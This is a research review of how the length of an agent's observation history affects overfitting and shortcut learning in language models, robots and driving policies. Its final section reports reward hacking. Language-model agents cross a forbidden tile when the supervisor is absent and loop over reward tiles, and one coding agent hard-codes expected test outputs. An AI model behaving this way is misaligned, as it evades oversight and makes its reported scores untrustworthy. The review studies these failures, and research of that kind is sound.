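The comparison between moves and boards mixes two difficulties. A model with only a list of moves has a longer input, but it also has to work out the board. Yuan and Xie separated them with a third version, which sees every earlier board and move followed by the current board. It has all the information that the board-only model has, plus a history that adds nothing useful. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that each model solved. (It uses the paper's more detailed results, in which the scores for moves alone differ slightly from those above.)

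| Model and puzzle | Starting board and moves | Current board only | All boards and moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5 | 97.1 | 91.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3 | 76.1 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1 | 75.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0 | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0 | 89.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3 | 79.8 | 67.4 |

Models given only the current board outperformed those given the full history in all six comparisons, by 19 points on average. On puzzles harder than those in training, they did better in five of the six comparisons and about the same in the other. Both kinds of model receive the current board, so the redundant history caused the difference. Yuan and Xie suggest that the extra text introduces spurious correlations.

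Other results in the paper suggest that the full record does harm mostly by slowing learning. The models with the full record also solved fewer puzzles during training, so they hadn't just memorised the training puzzles and then failed on new ones. The gap nearly disappeared when Yuan and Xie trained the models only on a fixed set of worked solutions, without reinforcement learning. Models that saw only the board were ahead by 1.4 points on average, and models with the full record did better in two of the six comparisons. This test was the closest of theirs to learning from a fixed dataset, where the theorem gives the most reason to expect a long history to do harm. In a separate test on Sudoku, longer supervised training before reinforcement learning closed the gap.

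When the only reward comes at the end, a good move in a failed attempt is penalized as much as the mistake that ruined it, so the signal for each move is unreliable even though the reward itself is always correct. In another test, Yuan and Xie replaced this reward with an exact score for every move, calculated by a puzzle-solving program, and skipped the worked solutions. On Futoshiki, Qwen3-4B with only a list of moves then solved 54.8% of the puzzles instead of 0.1%, so much of its earlier failure came from the sparse feedback. The redundant history still hurt performance, with models doing better on the board alone than on the full record in five of six comparisons. The largest gap was on an easier version of Sokoban, where Qwen2.5-3B scored 94.2% with the board and 0.2% with the full record.

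Yuan and Xie also took the history away from models that had trained with it. When Qwen3-4B could see only the current board, its solve rate fell from 89.1% to 39.2% on Sudoku, from 44.2% to 26.6% on Futoshiki and from 58.2% to 3.1% on Sokoban. When they instead removed the current board and kept the history, it solved almost nothing. They conclude that the model relies mainly on the current board. That is fair for Futoshiki, but the Sokoban model also depended on the history. It did not need to, since a model trained on the board alone solved 76.1% of the same kind of puzzle, more than the 58.2% solved by the model that trained with the history and kept it.

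### Deleting old reasoning

A language model normally processes all the earlier text before adding each token (a word or part of a word). In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) withheld most of that text from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, during both training and use. The model reasoned in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, the system deleted everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. Those 4,000 counted toward the next chunk, so five chunks allowed 24,000 tokens of reasoning in total. A comparison model had the same total but kept all of its text. Both models trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems and earned a reward of 1 for each correct answer within the limit.

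The restricted model scored somewhat higher on three mathematics competitions, and about the same or slightly higher on science questions and programming tasks. Its main advantage was that it needed less computation. Computation grows with the square of the reasoning length if the model keeps all its text, but only in proportion to the length if it deletes the old text. At 24,000 tokens, this shortened each training step only from 249 seconds to 215. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training would take 7 months instead of 27 on a single H100 chip.

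The restricted model also generalised better to long reasoning. It kept improving when it could use up to 128,000 tokens, whereas the comparison model stopped improving near its training limit of 24,000.

Two results suggest that these gains may have a cause other than reduced overfitting. First, training with 4,000-token chunks gave slightly lower accuracy than training with 8,000-token chunks, and 2,000-token chunks did clearly worse. Second, Aghajohari and colleagues took the comparison model, which had trained with all its text, and began deleting old text only after training. Its score on one competition rose by nearly 4%, almost as much as it had gained from reinforcement learning. They suspect that a model whose context never grows beyond 8,000 tokens behaves as if it still had plenty of room, and so keeps working instead of settling for an early answer. The improvement was smaller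 with 16,000-token chunks.

Deletion does little harm here because the model wrote the deleted text itself. It can repeat an important result before the chunk ends or work it out again later. An agent in the T-maze cannot recreate a sign that it has forgotten. Large crosswords are more like the T-maze, because the solver has to keep track of many words it has already found. When Aghajohari and colleagues tested two larger models on crosswords without any special training, deleting old text made little difference on 7×7 grids but lowered the scores on 14×14 grids.

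### A short buffer with a summary

The puzzle and mathematics models could rely on the board or on their own notes. Many agents have no such record and must decide what to remember. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*. They used in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a new task from its history while its network's weights stay fixed. In their Key-to-Door task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and door. Once it has found them, it should go straight to them on later attempts.

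Wang and colleagues' agent sees a buffer holding an exact record of at most the last 32 steps, along with a small summary of everything before them. When the buffer is full, the network writes a new summary and clears the buffer. They compared this agent with a full-history agent, a conventional recurrent network, and an agent with a sliding window of 40 steps. They trained every agent on tasks of at most 500 steps and also tested them for 4,000 steps. The table gives the number of doors reached in Key-to-Door and the results in MazeRunner, where the agent must reach three goals in a hidden maze with scrambled controls.

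| What the agent keeps | Doors, 500-step task | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Share of maze goals, 500-step task | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer and summary | 29.1 | 46.0 | 80% | 26.6 |
| Full history | 27.4 | 28.2 | 74% | 0.8 |
| Recurrent network's memory | 29.6 | 40.6 | 64% | 19.1 |
| Sliding window | 24.1 | 4.9 | 75% | 2.6 |
| Buffer without summary | 2.0 | 2.9 | 74% | 19.2 |

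Withholding the old steps improved generalisation to longer runs and reduced memory use, but it brought no clear gain in accuracy over the full history at the length used in training. After 4,000 steps, the buffer and summary took up about 1% of the space that the full history needed. One drawback of the summary is that the agent using it learned Key-to-Door more slowly than the other agents that mastered the task.

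The last row shows that the effect of a short buffer depends on the task. In Key-to-Door, the agent without a summary forgets where the key is and achieves almost nothing. In a 128-cell T-maze, it chooses the correct side 51% of the time, while every agent with a longer memory always chooses correctly. In MazeRunner, though, an agent with the same buffer does as well as one with the full history over 500 steps and far better over 4,000.

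The collapse in the full-history agent's performance in long runs may be due to histories longer than any it handled in training, rather than to overfitting to old observations. An agent that trained for 500 steps has never handled a history of 4,000 steps, whereas the buffer is never longer than it was in training. When Wang and colleagues wiped the full-history agent's memory after every attempt at the same maze, its performance still declined, so the accumulated history can't be the only cause.

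The sliding window tests truncation less directly than its length suggests. Each of the network's three layers can pass on information from 39 steps further back, so a decision can draw on nearly 120 steps. Like the full history, the sliding window also handled unfamiliar positions in the long runs.

Clearing a trained agent's summary again had a different effect from training without one. On a card-counting task and in the long MazeRunner runs, the agent whose summary was cleared did much worse than an agent that had never had one. The cleared agent had not learned the strategy that works with the buffer alone.

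### From small tasks to larger ones

*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why restricted agents might cope better with larger tasks. An agent that groups situations into a few categories has probably met every category in training, whereas one that distinguishes many situations is likely to face new ones in a larger task.

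Their bound on the loss in a new task has a U shape. As the number of groups rises, the agent can represent the best policy more accurately, but it also meets more groups that it knows nothing about. After T training steps with N groups, the term for unfamiliar groups is

(N − 1) / (T + N − 1)

Their example is a version of the children's game "hot and cold". The agent moves in four directions on an unlimited grid and learns only whether its last move brought it closer to the goal. Each step of history has eight possible combinations of move and feedback, so there are 64 two-step histories and 4,096 four-step histories. After 10,000 training steps, the term is 0.6% for two steps and 29% for four. A fifth step would raise it to 77%. These figures depend on the strong assumption that every possible pattern of visits to the groups is equally likely in training and in the new task.

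The example also shows that forgetting too much can hurt performance. Mustakim and Lehnert gave an agent only the last few steps of its history, which it used to choose moves from a lookup table. They built the table by working out every situation that could arise within a fixed number of steps from starting points at most three steps from the goal, so the agent had no sampling errors to overfit to. When they then started it further from the goal, it made many more wrong moves with one or two steps of history than with four.

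A window is an inefficient summary for this game. Mustakim and Lehnert show that the agent could play almost perfectly with eight groups, one for each direction of travel. Using those eight groups would reduce the term for unfamiliar groups to 0.07% and keep the information that a window needs several steps to capture.

### The missing experiment

None of these five studies varied the amount of noise in the reward. The random problems and the microgrid used exact rewards, and the puzzle and mathematics models earned a reward for a correct solution. Wang and colleagues gave their agents the true rewards of the tasks, and Mustakim and Lehnert calculated the right moves directly. The experiments therefore can't show whether a short history makes an agent less likely to overfit to a noisy reward.

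Yuan and Xie's test with exact feedback for every move comes closest to addressing the question, because it made the learning signal more reliable. But the test also removed the training on worked solutions, and the reward was correct in both versions.

In the random problems, an agent with h = 1 can take the same action after the same observation and receive different rewards, because the hidden state differs. This variation resembles reward noise, and the learner has to average the rewards just as it would average random errors. However, a longer window lets the agent predict part of this variation by giving it more information about the hidden state, whereas no window would let it predict a grader's random mistakes.

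A direct test would repeat the experiment on random problems with random errors added to the recorded rewards, and score the resulting policies on the true reward. If the errors double the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, the learner needs four times as many records to estimate an average equally well. In theory, the dataset size at which h = 2 overtakes h = 1 should therefore increase by up to a factor of about four. It would probably increase less in practice, because some of the overfitting comes from errors in the estimated transitions, which noisy rewards do not affect.

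## Robot and driving experiments that learn from demonstrations

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert performing a task, without a reward. The usual method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the observations that led up to it. Experimenters can then measure how well the policy predicts the expert's actions in held-out recordings, and how well it performs the task when it acts on its own.

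Imitation learning is a useful test of long histories even without a reward, because the dataset is fixed, as in batch reinforcement learning, and a long history contains many spurious features that predict the expert's actions. The most important is the expert's previous action. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a tenth of a second ago, so a policy that can infer the driver's last action can predict the next one without using its view of the road.

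### More information and worse driving

In the standard example, from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), two policies learn to drive from the same recordings. Both see the road, but only one also sees the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy that sees it learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. The paper calls this problem causal confusion, meaning that the policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the reason for it.

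A history contains many such traces of past actions. De Haan and colleagues point to an earlier study in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The network that received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than the network without it, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But when driving, it covered only a little over half the other network's distance, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

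In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five simple control tasks and video games. Policies without this addition approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action again predicted held-out actions better but scored lower.

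### Policies that repeat their last action

A policy can copy its previous action even when that action isn't one of its inputs, because two successive observations often reveal it. Wen, Lin and colleagues named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) and illustrated it with a car at a traffic light.

Suppose a recording has 100 frames. The light is red for the first 50, while the driver brakes, and green for the last 50, while the driver accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one frame, the first green one. A policy that relies on the light but misreads it in two frames scores worse, so training favours copying. When the copying policy drives, it starts with the brake on and never releases it.

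Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated robots. The policies received the positions of the robot's joints but not their speeds, so a single observation lacked information the expert had used. To measure copying, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert in all six tasks. For the one-legged Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the cloned policy and 0.0086 for the expert. Some of the cloned Half-Cheetah robots never started to move.

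The table shows the average reward per episode, which the policies never saw in training.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two observations, copying suppressed | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Half-Cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
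| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

Adding the second observation raised the average reward in five of the six tasks despite the copying, although the gain for Hopper was within the variation between runs. Cutting the window to one observation would therefore have been the wrong fix for most of these robots. Wen and colleagues instead kept both observations and limited what the network could retain from them. They trained it so that a rival network could recover no more about the previous action from its internal features than the next action already revealed.

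This method made the policies worse at predicting the expert's actions. In Hopper, a version that used only the rival network had about ten times the plain policy's error on held-out actions, but it scored 683 compared with the plain policy's 293. Choosing between the two by held-out error would have selected the policy that performed worse.

Wen and colleagues conclude that there is no overfitting, since predictions on held-out data improve with a longer window. This is correct under the usual definition, where an overfitted model does well on its training data and badly on new data of the same kind. Under a broader definition that includes any loss caused by limited data, copying counts as overfitting only if more demonstrations would stop it.

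### How a policy's own errors change what it sees

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that with enough demonstrations, cloning learns the expert's policy even when the observations contain spurious features, provided that the recordings include every situation and the network can represent that policy. They attribute the failures of cloned policies to distribution shift, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings, rather than to confusion about causes.

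In the traffic example, the light is green with the brake still on in one frame out of 100 when the driver is in control, but in 50 out of 100 when the copying policy is. A mistake in this situation therefore ruins the drive, even though it barely raises the policy's error on the recordings.

The size of this effect has a known bound. A policy that errs at a rate ε on the expert's recordings can make up to T²ε errors in an episode of T steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 errors, or one at every step. If the policy meets no situation more than C times as often as the expert does, the bound falls to TCε. In the traffic example, this is 100 × 50 × 0.01 = 50, which is exactly the number of green frames in which the copying policy brakes.

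Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- **Easy:** the network can represent the expert's policy, so more recordings are enough.
- **Goldilocks:** it cannot, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation that the policy will reach. The recordings and a simulator can then keep the errors roughly proportional to Tε.
- **Hard:** the network cannot represent the expert's policy, and the policy reaches situations that the expert never visits. Good performance then requires the expert to say what to do in them.

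DAgger, the best-known way to collect such advice, repeatedly runs the learner, asks the expert to label the situations it reached, and adds them to the training data. When Wen and colleagues tried DAgger on the Walker with 1,000 queries, the reward rose from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428.

In this scheme, if shortening the window removes an observation the expert relied on, the policy can no longer represent what the expert does, and the problem leaves the easy regime. The observation's absence can also create a new spurious feature. In a T-maze with a wide corridor, for example, the expert might read the sign and then walk along the side where the goal lies. A policy that can't see the sign will learn to turn towards the side it is walking on. That rule is always right in the recordings, so more recordings of the same kind would only confirm it, but the policy has no way to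 choose the correct side to begin with. Spencer and colleagues accept that causal confusion is the right description when a hidden variable like this influences the expert.

### Nearly 200 policies with windows of different lengths

Most early studies compared one or two window lengths on a single dataset. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT (2026) varied the window length, the amount of data and the network together. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, which produce a short sequence of robot movements by refining random numbers step by step, on five simulated tasks. For each task, they trained on N/2, N and 2N demonstrations, where N is the number a researcher would typically have.

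| Task | Demonstrations (N/2, N, 2N) | Window lengths tested | Long windows compared with short ones at N/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an object | 25, 50, 100 | 1 to 20 | No worse |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 50, 100, 200 | 1 to 20 | Worse |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 80, 160, 320 | 1 to 20 | Worse |
| Grasp a brick, move it to the centre and return it | 12, 24, 48 | 4 to 48 | Better |
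| Push a block to the centre and return it | 24, 48, 96 | 4 to 80 | Worse |

Short windows are enough for the first three tasks. The last two need memory, because the block or brick can start on either side and the robot has to return it to the side it started on. With N/2 demonstrations of the pushing version, policies with long windows did worse than those with short windows, even though the short-window policies could only guess the side.

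More data reduced the harm. With 2N demonstrations, the drop on the square nut was no longer statistically significant. With N or more, long windows helped in the push-and-return task, as expected for a task that needs memory. The simulated microgrid showed the same pattern.

Agarwal and colleagues also separated memory failures from handling failures by counting how often the robot returned the block to either side, and how often that side was correct. When long-window policies returned the block, they usually chose the correct side, even with N/2 demonstrations. Their main difficulty was pushing the block at all. The extra observations had interfered with a skill that short-window policies learned from the same demonstrations.

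This would explain why performance fell so little on the lifting and grasping tasks. A gripper can still hold a block when its grasp is slightly off, but a small error in pushing sends the block off course. In the grasp-and-return demonstrations, the gripper always closed on the centre of the brick. Long-window policies closed it more than a centimetre from the centre on average and still succeeded.

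Short windows caused their own problem in grasp-and-return, because a robot holding a brick looks much the same on the way to the centre as on the way back. With only four observations, the policy switched between the two plans and moved jerkily. This took the robot into unfamiliar positions, where it collided with things or missed its grasp. More data did not fix this, so the loss was asymptotic bias.

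For the square nut with N/2 demonstrations, longer windows reduced the error on both training and held-out recordings, but also reduced the success rate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting that worsens distribution shift. The diagnosis is tentative because each result comes from a single training run. They saved up to 13 versions of most policies during training and reported the one with the highest success rate in the simulator. Some of those versions predated the overfitting, so a long window may lower the success rate more for a designer who cannot test every version.

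The choice of network also mattered. The best network kept the past observations separate and let the part that generates movements draw on each of them. A more common design joins the observations into one long list of numbers. The two did about equally well with short windows, but the first did better with long windows and little data. A third design, a transformer used in some earlier work on long histories, failed on most of the simulated tasks. Some of the poor reputation of long histories may therefore come from the networks researchers used to test them.

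### Training on a mixture of window lengths

A designer with few demonstrations can train a policy on windows of many lengths instead of choosing one. Agarwal and colleagues also tried this, drawing a length m at each training step and showing the policy only the last m observations. In the version that worked best with little data, training began with the shortest window and gradually added longer ones until the halfway point. After that, it used the full window 80% of the time and a random shorter one otherwise.

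With N/2 demonstrations, this raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best ordinary long-window policy, depending on the task. Long-window policies then did as well as the best short-window policy on the three tasks where long windows had hurt performance. With N demonstrations, it did not reduce performance. When there was already enough data for ordinary long-window training, a simpler version that used the 80/20 mixture from the start worked better.

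A likely reason is that the short windows force the policy to learn the handling skill from recent observations, which are enough for that skill. The policy can then use older observations where they help. Because the policy has also trained on short windows, truncating its history at run time does not put it in a completely unfamiliar situation. Agarwal and colleagues suggest varying the window during use but did not test this.

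Hu, Zaech and colleagues (2026), in *AR-VLA*, use a related technique in a robot controller that keeps a long record of its own movements. During training, they hide a different random part of that record for each future action, so that the controller must also use the camera and the instructions.

### Too few of the possible histories

In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) blame poor coverage, meaning that a set of demonstrations contains very few of the possible histories. For example, a robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to coffee may miss the spoon several times before it succeeds. Its history is then unlike any in the demonstrations, even though its situation is the same as the expert's.

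In one experiment, a simulated robot had to enter the password 1112134 on a keypad whose buttons changed places in every episode. It had to know how many digits it had already pressed, because the digit after a 1 could be 1, 2 or 3. A policy with a plain history got 56% of the seven digits right.

Mark and colleagues then also trained the policy's image encoder, the part of the network that processes camera images, to predict how many buttons the robot had pressed, which should have been ideal help. The predictions improved on held-out recordings of the expert. On the policy's own attempts, however, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, barely better than guessing among seven possibilities, and the policy's score fell to 19%. The encoder had evidently learned to count from cues that were reliable only in the expert's recordings.

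The proposed remedy, Big Picture Policies, replaces the history with the current observation and a few keyframes. The designer writes a yes-or-no question about an important event, such as whether the gripper has just picked up a mug. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks for that event once a second, and the system keeps the first frame of each event. In the sugar example, an attempt with five misses and an attempt with none would produce the same keyframes.

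The table shows results on a real two-armed robot. The third method keeps the full set of past frames and trains the policy to predict its own past actions.

| Task | Current observation | Plain history | History and past-action prediction | Keyframes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap mugs in a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
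| Sort and restack a puzzle (partial credit) | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

The policy with plain history did worse than the policy with no history on two of the four tasks, although all four need memory. On the marshmallow task, the policy with plain history sometimes moved the empty gripper to the bowl and opened it, as if replaying a demonstration. Each task had only about 20 trials, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

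Keyframes are a state representation, like the marked grid in Battleship, rather than a window of recent history. They discard most of the recent observations and can keep very old ones. Their weakness is that a person has to know in advance which events matter.

### Coverage or ordinary overfitting?

Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage, not the network's architecture or training objective. The MIT results make this hard to accept in full, because changing only the network altered how much a long window hurt performance on the same demonstrations. One of Mark and colleagues' own tests also casts doubt on the conclusion. They trained password policies on identical recordings to predict either the next 10 actions or the next 50. The policies with the longer target scored much higher and kept better track of the digits in their own attempts, so the objective clearly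 mattered. A plausible reason is that copying the last action predicts the next movement well but the fiftieth poorly.

The two accounts are otherwise compatible. When the recordings cover a limited range of situations, many rules fit them equally well, and the network and training method determine which one the policy learns. Both groups also found that more data helps. On the mug task, additional demonstrations made the plain-history policy worse at first, but with enough of them it matched the keyframe policy.

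The two studies' results differ most on the marshmallow task. Mark and colleagues reached 25% success with a plain history and 250 demonstrations. Agarwal and colleagues adapted the task to their own robot and report high success with 100 demonstrations and a window of 92 observations. Network choice does not seem to explain the difference, since all three of their designs did about equally well on this task. The robots differed, and so did the histories. Mark and colleagues used only four past frames, three seconds apart. Without a test on the same robot, the cause remains unclear.

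Better coverage can also come from recordings of other tasks. In *Long-WAM*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to predict later video frames from earlier ones, using about 10,000 hours of video from robots and from people wearing cameras, and then trained it to control a robot. On simulated household tasks, its success rate rose from 63.3% with no history to 78.7% with 19.2 seconds of history. A model whose video training had not run strictly from past to future gained nothing overall from the longer history. The history may have helped because predicting video trains a model to use the past for something other than guessing an expert's next action.

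### Shortcuts that survive more data

In some experiments, more data has not been enough. *Workspace Models* (Dashora, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small task much like the T-maze. The agent has to reach +1 or −1 by step L, and sees which one is the goal only once, at a random moment. Policies that received the full history succeeded less often as L grew, and their success appeared to level off as the number of demonstrations rose. The observations contained everything the policy needed, so by Spencer and colleagues' argument enough data should have worked. Either the policy needed far more data than was tested, or the training method could not find the right rule.

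On harder robot tasks, Dashora and colleagues used a vision-language model during training to mark the important parts of past images, and trained an encoder to compress them into a short summary. Policies that acted on this summary succeeded in 91.5% of trials on average, compared with 66.8% for policies that received keyframes. Policies with keyframes or a thinned-out history often remembered correctly but handled objects badly. In a three-drawer task, for example, a policy might choose the right drawer but miss the handle. This matches the MIT finding that a long history can harm skills that do not depend on it.

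A simulated drone provides a more extreme case. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a policy on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight through forests. Its typical error on held-out frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 test missions. To find out which inputs the policy used, Lee swapped them between frames one at a time. Swapping the last command changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The expert's next command was usually within about 0.02 metres per second of the last one, so repeating the last command was as accurate as the trained policy. Using the camera could therefore barely reduce the training error.

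Removing the last command from the inputs did not help, because the policy copied the drone's measured speed instead. A window of one observation would therefore not have prevented the problem. DAgger raised success to 21%, but further rounds did not improve it. Lee trained each version only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, prove that one kind of shortcut solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data removes it. In their setting, a large model proposes an action and a human operator sometimes overrides it. A small network then learns the correction, which is the operator's action minus the proposed one. If the model proposes moving 5 centimetres and the operator moves 3, the correction is −2. A network that receives the proposal as an input can learn to predict the 3 directly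 from the camera images and then subtract the 5. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction is then equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, which makes no use of what the large model has learned. They therefore withhold the proposal from the small network.

The theorem concerns an input that forms part of the training target, not an observation window. Guo and colleagues distinguish it from the copycat problem, in which the previous action merely predicts the next one. Even in their setting, the clone of the operator would be accurate with unlimited data, so the shortcut does harm because operators intervene rarely. The proof also allows the small network to compute any function of its inputs, so it would still apply without the proposal if the images and the robot's state determined what the large model would propose. Withholding the proposal presumably helps because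 a small network cannot work out the proposal from those inputs.

### What carries over to agents trained on rewards

The most severe copycat failures should be rarer in agents that learn from rewards while acting than in cloned policies. A car that stays stopped at a green light earns no reward for making progress, so training pushes it to do something else. DAgger's improvement in the Walker supports this, because DAgger also trains a policy on the situations that its own actions create.

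Batch reinforcement learning has only part of this protection, because the recordings may not include both the better and the worse action. If every driver in the dataset moved off promptly, the data do not show what happens to a car that waits, so an agent trained on them can have the same coverage problem as a cloned policy.

The experiments provide less evidence about noisy rewards. None of them added random mistakes to the expert's actions to see whether long windows became more harmful. Copying also differs from fitting random errors, because the link between one action and the next is a real regularity in the expert's behaviour and does not average out. That link is more like a spurious feature in a reward, such as the length of an answer.

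A long history also doesn't always lead an agent to copy its earlier actions. Wen and colleagues expect copying when successive actions are strongly related and the history reveals the earlier ones. In Yuan and Xie's experiments, language models solving puzzles could see all their earlier moves, but the redundant history did little harm when the models learned only from worked solutions. A move in Sokoban or Sudoku is probably much less useful for predicting the next move than braking at one moment is for predicting braking at the next.

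Lee's swap test would work equally well on an agent trained with rewards, since it needs no expert and no new training. A designer could replace an old observation that should not matter with one from another episode and check whether the agent's action changes. If it does, the agent depends on that observation, and a shorter window might help. If the action stays the same, but changes a lot when the designer swaps the current speed or the last command, a shorter window would leave that shortcut in place.

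## Experiments on agents that exploit flawed rewards

A robot that copies an expert has no reward to exploit. The direct way to test whether a short window keeps an agent from exploiting a flawed reward is to train the same agent on that reward with several window lengths, then measure the true reward each version earns. Only one of the studies below did this, as a side check in a single small environment. The others varied something else or changed what an already trained agent could see, so their evidence is indirect.

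### Two steps of history or ten

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, into text for language models. In a puzzle called Absent Supervisor, the shortest path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. Crossing it reduces the agent's reward only if a supervisor is present. A hidden reward, which the agent never receives, counts the crossing as a violation either way.

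The experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the standard runs, each model saw only its last two steps. All four learned to exploit the supervisor's absence. The largest reached a training reward of about 40 but a hidden reward of only about 25. Before training, all four had scored near the minimum on both rewards, so the gap came from training.

Çağatan and Zhao then compared histories of two and ten steps, using a prompt that encouraged the agent to explore. They hoped that a longer history would help the agent notice it was repeating an exploit, but the agent settled on the same shortcut with either length.

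This result is limited evidence about exploits in general, because it comes from one puzzle and the paper reports it only as training curves. The current grid also shows the agent everything it needs for the exploit, so a short observation window hid nothing useful. A better test would show the supervisor only at the start, like the sign in the T-maze. Suppose the supervisor is present half the time, the penalty for crossing the tile is 30 points, and the short path saves 2. An agent that has forgotten whether the supervisor is there would lose 15 points on average to save 2, so it would learn to avoid the tile, while an agent that remembers would learn to cross whenever the supervisor was away.

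A second puzzle, Boat Race, rewards the agent for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, although the designer wants it to complete laps. After training with a two-step history, the models stepped back and forth over one arrow. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a training reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, when completing laps would have earned about 50. GPT-5-mini repeated a similar loop without any training on the puzzle. It continued even though it could see its last four steps and had written in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

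### Better testing in a simulated epidemic

An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), addressed a related question by varying how well an agent could observe its environment. The agent was trained to manage a simulated COVID epidemic. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing rules. Its proxy reward penalises infections and strict rules. The true reward also includes the political cost of the rules.

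When Pan and colleagues increased the rate of random testing, the agent earned about the same proxy reward and slightly less true reward. This may be because better testing lets the agent tighten the rules before the public sees any sign of an outbreak. They saw this behaviour in larger networks trained on the same proxy, which acted early and kept both hospital use and restrictions low, but in a politically damaging way.

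This is weak support for short windows. The effect was small, and it appeared in the only environment where they ran this experiment. More testing also makes each observation more accurate without lengthening the history. The two changes are related, since a week of unreliable test results can carry about as much information as one day of good ones, but a longer history also gives the agent many more distinct inputs. Their insulin-dosing task would have suited a direct test of window length, but they kept the agent's window fixed at 48 steps, which covers the previous four hours of readings at five-minute intervals.

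True reward fell more in experiments that varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. These experiments tested nine flawed proxies in four environments. For five of the proxies, larger networks ended up with less true reward, and for four of those the drop was sudden.

One of the sudden drops occurred in a traffic simulation, where the agent controls a car joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy is average speed. Suppose nine cars drive at 30 metres per second while the agent's car waits on the ramp, so the average across all ten is 27. If the agent's car merges and all ten slow to 25, the average falls, so the agent gets more reward by never merging. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, while large ones learned to stop the car on the ramp.

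Pan and colleagues treat network size, training time, and the precision of actions and observations as ways to enlarge the set of policies that an agent can find. A longer observation window also enlarges this set, so their results give some reason to expect that it would lead to more exploitation. The analogy is loose, because a longer window gives the agent different observations, while a larger network helps it make better use of the same ones. Larger networks did no harm with the other four proxies. In one version of the video game Riverraid, agents with larger networks earned more of both the proxy reward and the true reward.

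### When stronger agents exploit less

Tests of coding agents suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run one set of tests, each covering a single feature. A hidden set combined those features as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality.

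Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was larger. Even the strongest models had some gap, and gaps tended to grow with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

Part of this gap comes from poor coding. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each type of query and passed every visible test, but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the pieces did not work together. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, although they say it was not deliberate. They found few deliberate exploits. The most striking was a "compiler" that looked up the expected output of each visible test in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

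The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their rewards are flawed in different ways. In SpecBench, a correct program passes both sets of tests, so an agent that can write one has no need to cheat. In the traffic task, the intended behaviour earns less proxy reward than the exploit, so a better optimiser moves away from it. Limiting an agent may therefore reduce exploitation when the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour, but can increase it when a correct solution would earn full reward and the limit makes that solution too hard to achieve.

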